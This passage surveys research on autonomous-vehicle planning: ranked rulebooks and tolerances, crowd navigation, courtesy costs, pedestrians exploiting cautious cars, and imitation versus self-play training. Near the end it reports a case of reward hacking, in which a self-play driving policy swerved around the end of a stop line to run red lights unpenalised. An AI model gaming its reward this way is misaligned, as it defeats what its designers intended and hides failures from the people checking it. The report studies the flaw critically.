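Under a strict ranking, the car compares its options on the top rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Three rules can be ranked in six ways. The car waits under the four rankings with risk or the line at the top, and crosses with a poor view under the two with delay at the top. None of the six makes it cross with a clear view, which is probably what most drivers would do.

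A weighted sum does better here. If each unit in the table adds one penalty point, waiting totals 600, crossing with a clear view 27 and crossing with a poor view 211, so the car crosses once it can see. But if the truck has stopped on a bend where the view never becomes clear, the car can only wait or cross with a poor view, and it pulls out blind because 211 is less than 600. It would do the same for any delay longer than 211 seconds. Under a strict ranking with risk at the top, the car would never take that chance, even if that meant waiting forever behind an abandoned truck.

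### Tolerances and equal ranks

The car waits because strict ranking treats one collision per million manoeuvres as decisively worse than none. Wongpiromsarn adds a tolerance to each rule to prevent this. If ρ is the estimated risk of violating the rule and γ is the tolerance, the new score is

max(ρ − γ, 0)

so every option with a risk below γ counts as equally acceptable, and the lower rules decide between them. With a tolerance of 5 collisions per million, the three risk scores become 0, 0 and 195:

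| Ranking, highest first | No tolerance | Tolerance of 5 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, delay, line | Wait | Cross with a clear view |
| Risk, line, delay | Wait | Wait |
| Line first | Wait | Wait |
| Delay first | Cross with a poor view | Cross with a poor view |

The planner's setting now includes the tolerance. Under the ranking in the top row, the car waits if the tolerance is below 1, crosses with a clear view if it is between 1 and 200, and crosses blind if it is 200 or more. A strict ranking therefore protects people only if engineers choose a sensible tolerance for the top-ranked rule.

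Whether a crossing is acceptable depends on the measure of risk. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 simulated crossings end safely and one ends in a collision at 20 m/s. The average impact speed is 0.02 m/s and the worst case is 20 m/s. Wongpiromsarn also allows conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1 per cent, or ten crossings, it is 2 m/s. With a tolerance of 1 m/s, the crossing is acceptable on average but not by the other two measures.

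Ranking delay strictly above the line rule would instead make the car cross a double yellow line even to save one second. Engineers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank. Censi and colleagues allow equally ranked rules to be merged into one by adding their scores with positive weights. If a second over the line counts as much as ten seconds of delay, crossing with a clear view scores 20 + 60 = 80, so the car crosses only when it expects to wait longer than 80 seconds. This brings back weights, but only for rules that engineers are willing to trade against each other, and risk still ranks above both delay and the line rule.

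A rulebook can also leave delay and crossing the line unranked against each other. With the tolerance of 5, it then excludes only the blind crossing, and the company chooses between the other two options. Censi and colleagues wanted national or global regulations, written after public debate, to set the priorities for safety and liability, and wanted manufacturers to set the rest. They considered every priority below human safety open for discussion.

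One of their experiments shows why engineers shouldn't decide the whole ranking alone. A car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and made the impact slower. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, where the impact was harder but the other vehicle was at fault for being on the wrong side of the road.

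### Planners that use a ranking

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". This is hard to compute. With N rules there are 2^N combinations of rules kept and broken, which comes to 32,768 for 15 rules, and a planner has to replan several times a second.

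Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid searching through the combinations by turning the ranking into a weighted sum. They treat each rule as either kept or broken, and make each weight slightly more than double the one below it. With three rules, the weights are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so keeping the top rule adds more to the score than keeping both of the others, which together add 6.05. A small extra term breaks ties based on how wide a margin the car keeps its rules by.

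This works because the penalty for breaking a rule is almost the same no matter how badly the car breaks it, so even a very long delay cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking a higher-ranked rule. The drawback is that once the car has to break a rule, only the small extra term discourages it from breaking it badly.

Receding-horizon planning means that the car plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Veer and colleagues tried this in simulation with six ranked rules: avoid collisions, don't cross a solid line, don't cross a dashed line, line up with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and drive at 15 m/s or less. Every road scenario had a stationary car ahead:

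| Situation | What the car did | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Too late to stop, gap in the left lane | Changed lanes | Dashed line |
| Too late to stop, no gap | Passed on the shoulder | Solid line |
| Slow enough to stop, no gap | Stopped | Minimum speed |
| Stationary car only partly in the lane | Passed within the lane | None |

In two further scenarios, the car stopped at a stop sign and then either let a crossing vehicle go first or went ahead of it, depending on how far away that vehicle was. No plan took longer than 0.14 seconds to compute. But each scenario was run only once, and the planner knew in advance how the other vehicles would move.

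The stopped car would stay where it is even after the left lane had emptied, because both lane-line rules rank above the minimum-speed rule. The car behind the delivery truck has the same problem.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, at Boston University and the self-driving car company Motional, ran into this twice. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), they ranked lane keeping above minimum speed, and their simulated car stopped behind a parked vehicle. Stopping was correct under that ranking, but they thought it might be undesirable, so they relaxed the lane-keeping rule to let the car pass. In a longer version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a planner that could sense only 20 metres around it stopped in the same way. This time they moved the parked vehicle slightly to one side, noting that a "reach goal" rule would have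 made this unnecessary. Such a rule would differ from the ones they used, which had to hold at every moment, because a car needs to reach its destination only once.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios with rulebooks, includes a progress rule. But such a rule lets the car behind the truck get past only if it ranks at least as high as the rule about the line. *ScenicRules* therefore lets the ranking vary with the situation, so that an ambulance on duty can put progress above the rules of the road. It can also adjust a ranking to match people's judgements of recorded trajectories more closely, by swapping the priorities of groups of rules whenever this improves the match.

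Some recent planners give up strict ranking to compute faster. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, sort their rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The penalties differ by orders of magnitude from one tier to the next, but a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. The penalty also grows with the square of the violation, so a violation one tenth as large receives one hundredth of the penalty, and small violations are barely penalized. Behind the truck, such a planner might edge slightly over the line for a gain too small to make it cross completely.

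In exchange, the planner usually needs only 28 milliseconds, and it records how far the car strayed from each rule, so engineers can check afterwards which one gave way. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared the planner with replayed human driving in 150 recorded scenarios. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, its average compliance was 0.04 percentage points lower than the human drivers'. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface, mostly in scenarios where the car's path differed most from the human's.

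A ranking is also of little use if the planner detects a conflict too late. Suppose a car is overtaking a long lorry when a no-overtaking sign comes into view. If the car plans only two seconds ahead, it may no longer have room to return to the right-hand lane before the sign. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate how well the car would go on to keep to a rule from any position on the road. The planner includes that estimate when it scores each trajectory, so it penalises positions that are legal now but likely to lead to a violation.

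The study used three German motorway rules, ranked in this order: keep a safe distance, don't overtake after a no-overtaking sign, and don't drive faster than traffic in the lanes to the left. The training data were 100 recorded motorway scenes with the signs added. An ordinary planner began to avoid the left lane 50 metres before a sign, and the trained one about 70 metres before it. That is 1.3 seconds earlier at 15 m/s, the simulated cars' starting speed. The estimates for the rule about faster driving were erratic because that rule depends on the behaviour of many other vehicles.

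The evidence is limited. Huang and colleagues show maps of the estimates instead of counting violations. They also set the ordinary planner's detection range to 50 metres, and a longer range might have helped it too. Finally, they trained the network on one rule at a time, so the experiments didn't test how the ranking resolves conflicts between rules.

### Whether human habits justify breaking a rule

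Engineers could also base their tolerances on how people drive. The argument is that if most people drive slightly too fast or too close, a self-driving car must do the same to fit in with traffic and avoid getting in the way.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measures how far people deviate from two rules in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic from six US cities. For following distance, it uses the three-second rule, a recommended practice in the United States. A driver's score is the actual gap divided by the distance the car covers in three seconds, capped at 1. For speed, the score is the speed limit divided by the driver's speed, also capped at 1.

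| | Average score | Full compliance | Larger deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance** | 0.867 | Over 50% | About 20% scored below 0.75 |
| **Speed** | 0.967 | Over 60% | Scores below 0.75 were rare |

Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that drivers usually go no more than 25 per cent over the limit. But by their formula, a score of 0.75 means 33 per cent over, or 40 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Most of the drivers in these figures kept to the speed limit, and the share would have been higher if the analysis had included vehicles travelling at less than 80 per cent of it. Following too closely is more common than speeding, and probably more common than the table suggests, because a driver with nobody ahead gets a full score.

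But a gap of less than three seconds isn't necessarily dangerous. At 15 m/s, three seconds is 45 metres, while the cautious RSS distance calculated earlier was 25.7 metres. A driver could score as low as 0.57 and still keep that distance. A self-driving car's response time and braking can therefore justify following at 30 metres, without appealing to what people do.

How often people break a rule is also weak evidence of how much harm this causes. The recordings are 20-second segments, far too short to show whether drivers who follow closely crash more often. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that driving well differs from driving like a person. Their planner nearly matched the human drivers on safety and traffic rules, but scored 10.1 percentage points lower on two rules that measured how closely it followed the recorded human's route.

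Personal liability also discourages human drivers from breaking rules. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates parts of the UK Highway Code into a computer program, lists what a driver may weigh up before breaking one: the chance of being caught, the chance of an accident, the time saved and the size of the fine. A self-driving car has no driver who is liable for that decision. Rule-breaking that does little harm when some drivers do it occasionally could also do much more when a whole fleet does it all day.

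Human practice is better evidence of what other road users expect, which matters most for the lower-ranked rules. Censi and colleagues suggest learning from local drivers how much clearance to leave around obstacles, while keeping the safety rules at the top of the ranking regardless of the data. If most drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck once they can see that the way is clear, that is a reason to rank avoiding delay above staying behind the line. Waymo says its cars now cross in such cases. Some drivers also pull out when they can't see what is coming, but that is no reason to tolerate more collisions.

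## Negotiating with people: hesitation, courtesy and being taken advantage of

A self-driving car may be allowed to pass a stopped truck but still need an oncoming driver to slow down before it can get through. The car will wait too long if its planner never predicts that drivers will do this, and it will pull out and force people to brake if the planner relies on it too much. How cautious a car seems therefore depends partly on how its planner predicts people will react.

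### The freezing robot problem

Researchers studied this problem in small robots that had to cross crowded rooms. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described what happens when a planner treats people as obstacles with uncertain paths. Once the crowd becomes complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops. This is the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains how it comes about:

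1. The planner forecasts each person's path separately, for instance by assuming that they will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, give or take some random variation.
2. The uncertainty grows with every step into the future, so the area where each person might be gets larger.
3. The planner gives each path the robot could take a cost, based on its length and the risk of collisions.
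4. In a dense crowd, the areas where people might be cover the whole floor, so every path is costly. The robot stops or takes an essentially arbitrary detour.

Better forecasts of where people will walk help a robot in a thin crowd, but Trautman showed that even perfect forecasts would fail in a dense one. As the crowd grew, people's paths would fill the floor, and even the robot's best path would get worse without limit. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, even if they would make one for somebody coming the other way. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

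People get through crowds because they make room for one another, so Trautman put this into the forecast. His planner predicts the robot's path and everybody else's together. It multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is the margin they like to keep and α is the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when d is zero, 0.40 when d equals h and 0.99 when d is 3h. This makes near-collisions very unlikely, so the predicted paths bend around each other and the robot can plan to use a gap that hasn't opened yet.

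Trautman compared robot navigation planners over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that expected no cooperation from pedestrians behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, partly because sudden evasive moves carry risks of their own. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. But misjudging someone's intentions does far less harm among pedestrians indoors than on a road.

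Modelling people's reactions can also make a robot pushy, depending on who the planner expects to give way:

| What the planner assumes | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|
| People will keep to their paths whatever the robot does | It freezes in a dense crowd |
| People will give way to any path the robot takes | It pushes through |
| People and the robot will both adjust | It moves forward, but goes around anyone who doesn't make room |

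Trautman rejected the second assumption because it would make the robot "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. Under the third, the robot gives more weight to what it observes than to what it expected, so it changes course if somebody keeps coming. A car travelling at 15 m/s has less time to observe and adjust.

A robot that freezes also leaves other people to move around it. In a simulated head-on meeting in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), a conservative planner stopped the robot almost immediately, and the person had to do most of the avoiding. Real people may cooperate less. Zobel (2011) reports in *The way of the Droid is near* that passers-by generally ignored Trautman's robot while it moved with purpose, but started harassing it when it paused, and some tried to force it into a corner.

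### Planning for the other driver's response

A self-driving car can also change what people do. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built an interactive planner around this idea in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They first estimated what drivers try to achieve from how they drive, using inverse reinforcement learning. For each action the car could take, the planner then predicts the driver's best response, and it chooses the action with the best outcome for the car given that response.

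Sadigh and colleagues describe a self-driving car that needs to move into a lane where somebody is driving slightly behind it. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while an interactive planner merges in front because it predicts that the driver will brake. The interactive planner also produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to use a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. A user study suggested that people did respond in the intended ways.

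Human drivers do much the same. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a car that nudges into the next lane to make the cars there slow down. The paper describes interactive planning as a game in which the car leads and the human follows.

An interactive planner can fail because real drivers may not go along with its plan. A driver may not have seen the car, or may expect it to brake. In the merging test by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, for instance, the other driver would not make room. A driver who has braked for the same trick several times may also stop doing so. The planner therefore has to keep enough room to back out.

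### Putting a price on inconvenience

Even when the prediction is right, the driver who brakes bears a cost that the planner ignores. Sun and colleagues added that cost to the planner's own:

total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

The "driver's cost" covers safety, speed, comfort and progress towards a goal. The alternative is the cost the driver could have had if the car had behaved differently, and λ is the weight on courtesy. Sun and colleagues count only the increase over the alternative because a planner that had to account for all of the driver's cost, including the part it didn't cause, might become too conservative. The car also gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative.

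Here are some invented scores for a lane change, where the driver's cost would be 2 if nobody disturbed them:

| | Car's own cost | Driver's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Merge in front, small gap** | 3 | 7 | 3 + 5λ |
| **Merge in front, larger gap** | 5 | 4 | 5 + 2λ |
| **Merge behind** | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The car cuts in tightly if λ is below about 0.67, leaves a larger gap if λ is between 0.67 and 1.5, and merges behind if λ is above 1.5.

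The simulations by Sun and colleagues followed the same pattern. Without the courtesy term, the car merged so close that the human driver had to brake. As the term's weight, λ, rose, the car left more room, until the driver could keep a steady speed. When the driver started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind. In a left turn across the driver's path, the selfish car went at once and made the driver brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection.

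The choice of alternative matters as much as λ. In another simulation, a driver wanted to turn right into the path of the self-driving car, which was going straight on. The courteous car slowed down and let the driver go first if the alternative was a road without the car, or one where the car did all it could to help. The car went first if the alternative was that it carried on as before, because the driver would have had to slow down anyway. The first two alternatives can lead a car to give up its turn, which may confuse or delay the people behind it. With the third, the car avoids causing drivers new inconvenience but doesn't have to give way to everybody.

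Sun and colleagues also compared their model with recordings of real traffic. Adding courtesy brought its predictions significantly closer to the drivers' actual behavior, so drivers seem to make some allowance for others. Engineers could set λ to match such recordings, or higher. But on the road a planner has to estimate another driver's cost function, which was given in the simulations.

### The case against always yielding

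A very courteous car may have the opposite problem. If people know that it will always yield, they can step out or cut in without expecting to be hit. Millard-Ball made this argument in 2018 using game theory, and Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate it with a simple table of payoffs. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the car's:

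| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Pedestrian walks** | 1, −1 | −1,000, −100 |

Suppose the pedestrian believes the car will yield with probability p. Waiting is always worth −1, while walking is worth p − 1,000(1 − p), so walking is better only if p is above 99.8 per cent. Walking is worth 1 if the car is certain to stop, but about −9 if one driver in a hundred would carry on, in which case the pedestrian waits. Human drivers therefore keep their right of way largely because pedestrians can't be quite sure they will stop.

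A driver who cuts in risks less than a pedestrian does, because a collision may only dent the car. If the driver's payoff from a crash is −100, cutting in is worthwhile once p is above about 98 per cent. By this reasoning, cautious cars should have more trouble with other drivers than with pedestrians.

The payoffs are only illustrative. No car can guarantee that it will stop, either. At 15 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² travels another 14 metres after it reacts, so stepping out right in front of it is dangerous however cautious its planner is. People also obey rules for reasons other than fear of being run over, so Şahin and colleagues add the chance and severity of punishment, and any reward for following the rules, to the pedestrian's calculation.

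### Experiments with pedestrians and drivers

Şahin and colleagues tested the argument on 36 people, who had to deliver pizza across a busy street in virtual reality. Traffic came in two waves, about three seconds apart, and the first vehicle after the gap was either automated or human-driven. The automated cars always stopped for anyone who stepped into the road. Human drivers stopped only if the participant signalled to them, and then only half the time. Participants earned points for each delivery and sometimes had to cross early to get a bonus.

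| | Estimated chance of crossing early |
|---|---|
| **In front of an automated car** | 73% |
| **In front of a human driver who might not stop** | 26% |
| **Automated car, equal-risk comparison** | 71% |
| **Human driver, equal-risk comparison** | 72% |

The difference between the two kinds of car disappeared when the comparison equalised risk by leaving out crossings in front of drivers who might not have stopped. Participants therefore seem to have been responding to the risk rather than singling out self-driving cars. The chance of crossing early also fell from 38 per cent when participants were alone to 16 per cent when a police officer was present, even though the officer caught them only half the time.

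However, the researchers had told participants that automated cars would always yield, and let them practise crossing in front of one, so that they would act like people who have lived with such cars for years. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people will take advantage of a car they are sure will stop, but it provides little evidence of how sure pedestrians are that real robotaxis will stop. The participants were also young, with an average age of 25, and risked only losing a game.

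An earlier trial with drivers found a much weaker effect. TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) reports on a driving-simulator trial with 60 people, part of Britain's GATEway project. Participants had to cross a stream of cars travelling at 20 mph, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. Either 20 or 80 per cent of the cars were automated, identifiable by their roof sensors. An information sheet described these cars as risk-averse and law-abiding.

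Participants accepted an average gap of 4.42 seconds when most of the traffic was automated and 4.62 seconds when little of it was, a difference of less than two metres at 20 mph. They did not accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers, and they did not seek automated cars out. They pulled out in front of an automated car in 18 per cent of crossings when these cars made up 20 per cent of the traffic, and in 82 per cent when they made up 80 per cent. If drivers were exploiting individual automated cars, they should have accepted smaller gaps in front of them and chosen them more often than their share of the traffic.

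TRL also asked participants to overtake a slow vehicle while another car approached in the overtaking lane. They pulled out in front of the approaching car in 15 per cent of drives when it was automated (36 of 240) and 7.5 per cent when a human was driving it (9 of 120). This fits the theory, but TRL considered the numbers too small for a robust statistical test, and a few participants accounted for many of these manoeuvres. The sample was also skewed towards patient and careful drivers.

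In the virtual reality experiment, participants could learn that the automated cars would stop. In the simulator, automated and human-driven cars behaved the same way, so only the information sheet gave participants a reason to treat them differently. Both sets of results are consistent with people learning from experience how much they can take advantage of a cautious car. If people do learn this, the problem could grow as robotaxis become common, and grow faster in cities where the cars always yield.

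### Cut-ins, and cars that defend their gap

Some riders already describe robotaxis that hesitate and get cut off by other drivers. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. One said the car didn't dare to compete for a lane, and that it went very slowly after other drivers dared to cut in front of it. Another recalled a car that kept letting others go and stood still for more than 30 minutes. A third saw two robotaxis meet at a turn and block each other for 10 or 20 minutes, each apparently waiting for the other to move.

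These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. All the riders were under 30, most had used the same service, Baidu's Apollo Go, and they were describing rides from memory. They also couldn't know whether the other drivers had recognised a robotaxi and taken advantage of it. One rider noted that drivers in Wuhan don't necessarily yield to anybody.

A planner could respond by defending its space. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) deals with "road bullying", in which drivers cut in so closely that a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. According to a figure cited in the paper, 20.6 per cent of all cut-ins in Shanghai are this close. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front, usually has to brake and give up its place.

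One system uses a driver's recent movements to estimate how much that driver cares about different goals, such as speed. It then predicts how the driver would respond to each acceleration the car could make. If the driver hesitates, the car may speed up and close the gap. If the driver keeps coming, the system classifies them as aggressive and the car lets them in. In simulation, this improved safety by up to 79.8 per cent and comfort by up to 20.8 per cent compared with ordinary cruise control. However, the simulated drivers followed the kind of model that the system uses to predict behaviour. Real drivers may be harder to predict, and some may take the acceleration as a challenge.

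The proposal also conflicts with other ideas of good driving. Under RSS, a car should not insist on its right of way, and closing a gap leaves less room to the car in front. The courtesy term would usually penalise closing the gap too, since the other driver would have been better off if the car had kept its speed. A milder response is to hold a steady speed while the other driver is deciding, and to yield early and smoothly if they move across. This concedes less than braking at the first sign of movement, and it doesn't depend on frightening the other driver.

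### Braking that other drivers don't expect

Being cut off also affects the people behind. One rider told Deng and He that the car braked hard all the time when others overtook it or changed lanes. How dangerous this is depends mainly on how hard the car brakes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s and the driver behind is following at 10 metres, takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s²:

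| Braking by the car in front | What happens behind it |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | The gap shrinks to 7.6 metres |
| 5 m/s² | The gap shrinks to 3.3 metres |
| 8 m/s² | The driver behind hits the car at a relative speed of 8 m/s |

The driver behind is following too closely and would normally get much of the blame for a collision. But many drivers follow this closely, and a planner can allow for it by slowing earlier and more gently when the danger ahead permits. So a cautious planner that leaves long gaps but brakes hard whenever the situation is uncertain may be more dangerous than one that accepts shorter gaps and slows smoothly.

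The share of crashes in which a robotaxi is hit from behind doesn't show how often such hits happen. If human-driven cars had 10 crashes per million miles and robotaxis had 4, with 3 hits from behind in each case, the share would be 30 per cent for human-driven cars and 75 per cent for robotaxis, although both were hit from behind equally often. A high share may only mean that robotaxis avoid most other crashes. The rate per mile is a better measure, but it also depends on where the cars drive and how often they stop in traffic.

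Even a higher rate of rear-end collisions wouldn't prove that hesitation caused them. A car hit from behind may have braked for a plastic bag or a child, or may have been waiting at a red light. NHTSA's investigation of Zoox is more informative because it looked at the braking itself. To blame the planner's setting in other cases, investigators would need the sensor recordings and the car's speed in the seconds before impact. They could then replay the scene with a less cautious setting and see whether the car still braked as hard.

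## Caution and assertiveness in trained driving policies

Engineers can easily replay a scene with a less cautious setting if they set the planner's cost weights by hand. Many newer planners are neural networks with hundreds of thousands of learned numbers or more, none of which stands for caution. Engineers tune such a network, called a policy, mainly by choosing which driving it learns from and which behavior to reward.

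### Copying human drivers

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour cloning as the dominant way to train driving networks. The network sees recorded traffic situations and learns to output what the human driver did next. It picks up whatever trade-off the drivers made between risk and time, so nobody has to specify one.

A planner trained on recordings of human drivers also learns their bad habits. If it faithfully reproduced the recordings that Bogdoll and colleagues analysed, it would keep less than the recommended distance about as often as those drivers did. Engineers can leave out drivers they don't want it to copy, but if they remove everyone who speeds, they may also lose most of the examples of merging into fast traffic.

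Copying the average can even produce driving that no human would choose. Suppose half the drivers behind a stopped truck wait and the other half pull out and pass it. A network that minimises its average error may steer halfway out, into the path of oncoming traffic. *ConsistencyPlanner* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a network that can generate several different human-like responses to the same scene and follow one.

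Recordings also contain few near-misses. A small steering error can take the car into a situation no recorded driver faced, where its next error is likely to be larger. Rowe and colleagues argue that collecting more recordings doesn't solve this, because the network still isn't trained on the consequences of its own actions.

### Self-play with adjustable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Training optimises only for what the reward measures. In self-play, copies of the same policy also control all the other road users, so no human recordings are needed. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the company PlusAI, describes using this method to train autonomous trucks.

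The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it to train one policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days. They made the policy's style adjustable through reward conditioning, which works as follows:

1. At the start of each drive, the simulator gives every road user random weights on the parts of the reward. These include reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, driving smoothly and stopping at red lights.
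2. The policy receives its own weights as an input, together with its view of the road. It learns which behaviour earns the most under each combination.
3. After training, engineers choose a style by fixing the weights. If they lower the weight on red lights, the same network becomes more willing to run them.

Some of the simulated drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. No driver can see another's weights or goals, so the policy has to cope with every kind of driver. The simulator also varies the size of the vehicles, how they respond to the controls, and the timing of the traffic lights. Up to 5 per cent of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

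Some training details that don't look like safety choices also affect how cautious a policy is. The policy discounts later rewards, which discourages waiting. Suppose that a reward of 1 loses 1 per cent of its value for every second of delay, and that the penalty for running a red light is 0.3. Waiting 10 seconds loses about 0.1, so the car waits. Waiting 60 seconds loses about 0.45, so it runs the light. The loss from waiting equals the penalty at about 36 seconds. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues addressed this by capping red lights at 10 seconds during training, so a policy with a high weight on red lights never learned that running one could increase its reward. It then waited at much longer lights in tests as well. They also gave the cars a small penalty for each moment spent moving but none for standing still, which made them wait more readily at junctions.

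With weights that put safety first for everybody, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the cars shared the road only with copies of themselves, unlike human drivers.

In self-play, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce effective but "alien" conventions that are incompatible with people, and they add a small amount of recorded human driving to prevent this. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for driving as a model of human drivers would. Both methods bring back some of the human habits, good and bad, that self-play leaves out.

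### Which traffic rules emerged in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. They hope to use the policy in a real car there. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's.

The reward allowed driving styles to differ widely. A driver gained 0.25 for reaching a waypoint on the route and lost C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C was a random weight between 0 and 1. A collision at 10 m/s cancelled out eight waypoints for the most careful driver, with a C of 1, but less than half of one for a driver with a C of 0.05. For drivers with a C of 0.5 or more, a collision also ended the drive, so they could earn no further rewards.

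Sisask and colleagues then built test scenes to find out which traffic rules their better policy had learned without a specific reward for following them:

| Rule | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | Succeeded in 127 of 128 scenes |
| Give way when joining from a side road | The car on the side road went first in 59% of 63 scenes |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | Stopped in 39% of 64 scenes |
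| Give way to a pedestrian already crossing | Did so in 85% of 64 scenes, usually by passing behind the person |

The policy learned the rules that helped it reach its waypoints or avoid a crash. None of the side-road scenes ended in a collision, so the cars had found a way to take turns, but it wasn't the one in the traffic code. A human driver on the main road would expect a car on the side road to wait. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

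Stop signs posed a similar problem because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from give-way signs. Sisask and colleagues therefore didn't penalise driving past one without stopping. They later watched 117 stop-sign violations on a standard benchmark. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In another 24 per cent, it stopped for somebody, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

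The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the policy swerved the car into the oncoming lane and around the end of the line, running the light without a penalty. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In most of the other violations, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, because of a mismatch between the two simulators.

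All the weights, including the one on red lights, were at their maximum in these tests. A higher red-light weight would not have helped, since the car avoided the penalty altogether. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising cars for driving through the junction on red, whichever lane they use. Giving way is harder to reward, because they haven't found a general method for computing whether a car has done it. They suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers.

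The policy could also obstruct traffic at these settings. It got stuck in 17 per cent of the benchmark scenarios, sometimes because it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another head-on, and both cars braked without making room for each other.

Reward conditioning produced different driving styles, but its effect was uneven across the range of weights. Drivers with a very low weight on leaving the road did so more often, but differences in weight above 0.25, which covers three-quarters of the range, had no effect. Of the collisions, 49 per cent involved a driver with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about a fifth of random pairs would include one. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a high weight gave a driver little protection against one with a low weight.

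### A safe planner, an assertive one and a hybrid

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of planner in the same 1,000 demanding traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The rule-based planner generates 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the best, but it can't change lanes. The self-play policy learned from rewards for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, without reward conditioning. The imitation planner learned from human recordings.

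The hybrid starts with the rule-based planner. If all 15 options would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, it takes the self-play policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for one second and picks the best. The table gives the share of scenes in which each planner caused a collision and the share in which it reached its goal:

| Planner | Collisions, reacting traffic | Goal reached, reacting traffic | Collisions, replayed traffic | Goal reached, replayed traffic |
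|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based** | 1.7% | 24.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| **Self-play** | 4.0% | 80.2% | 21.2% | 63.7% |
| **Hybrid** | 0.5% | 66.7% | 14.6% | 57.3% |
| **Imitation** | 14.3% | 34.0% | 8.7% | 46.4% |

In traffic where other cars react by braking for the car ahead, the rule-based planner was fairly safe but failed to get through three-quarters of the scenes. The self-play policy usually got through but had more than twice as many collisions. The hybrid had the fewest collisions and completed most of the scenes, so it outperformed the rule-based planner on both measures.

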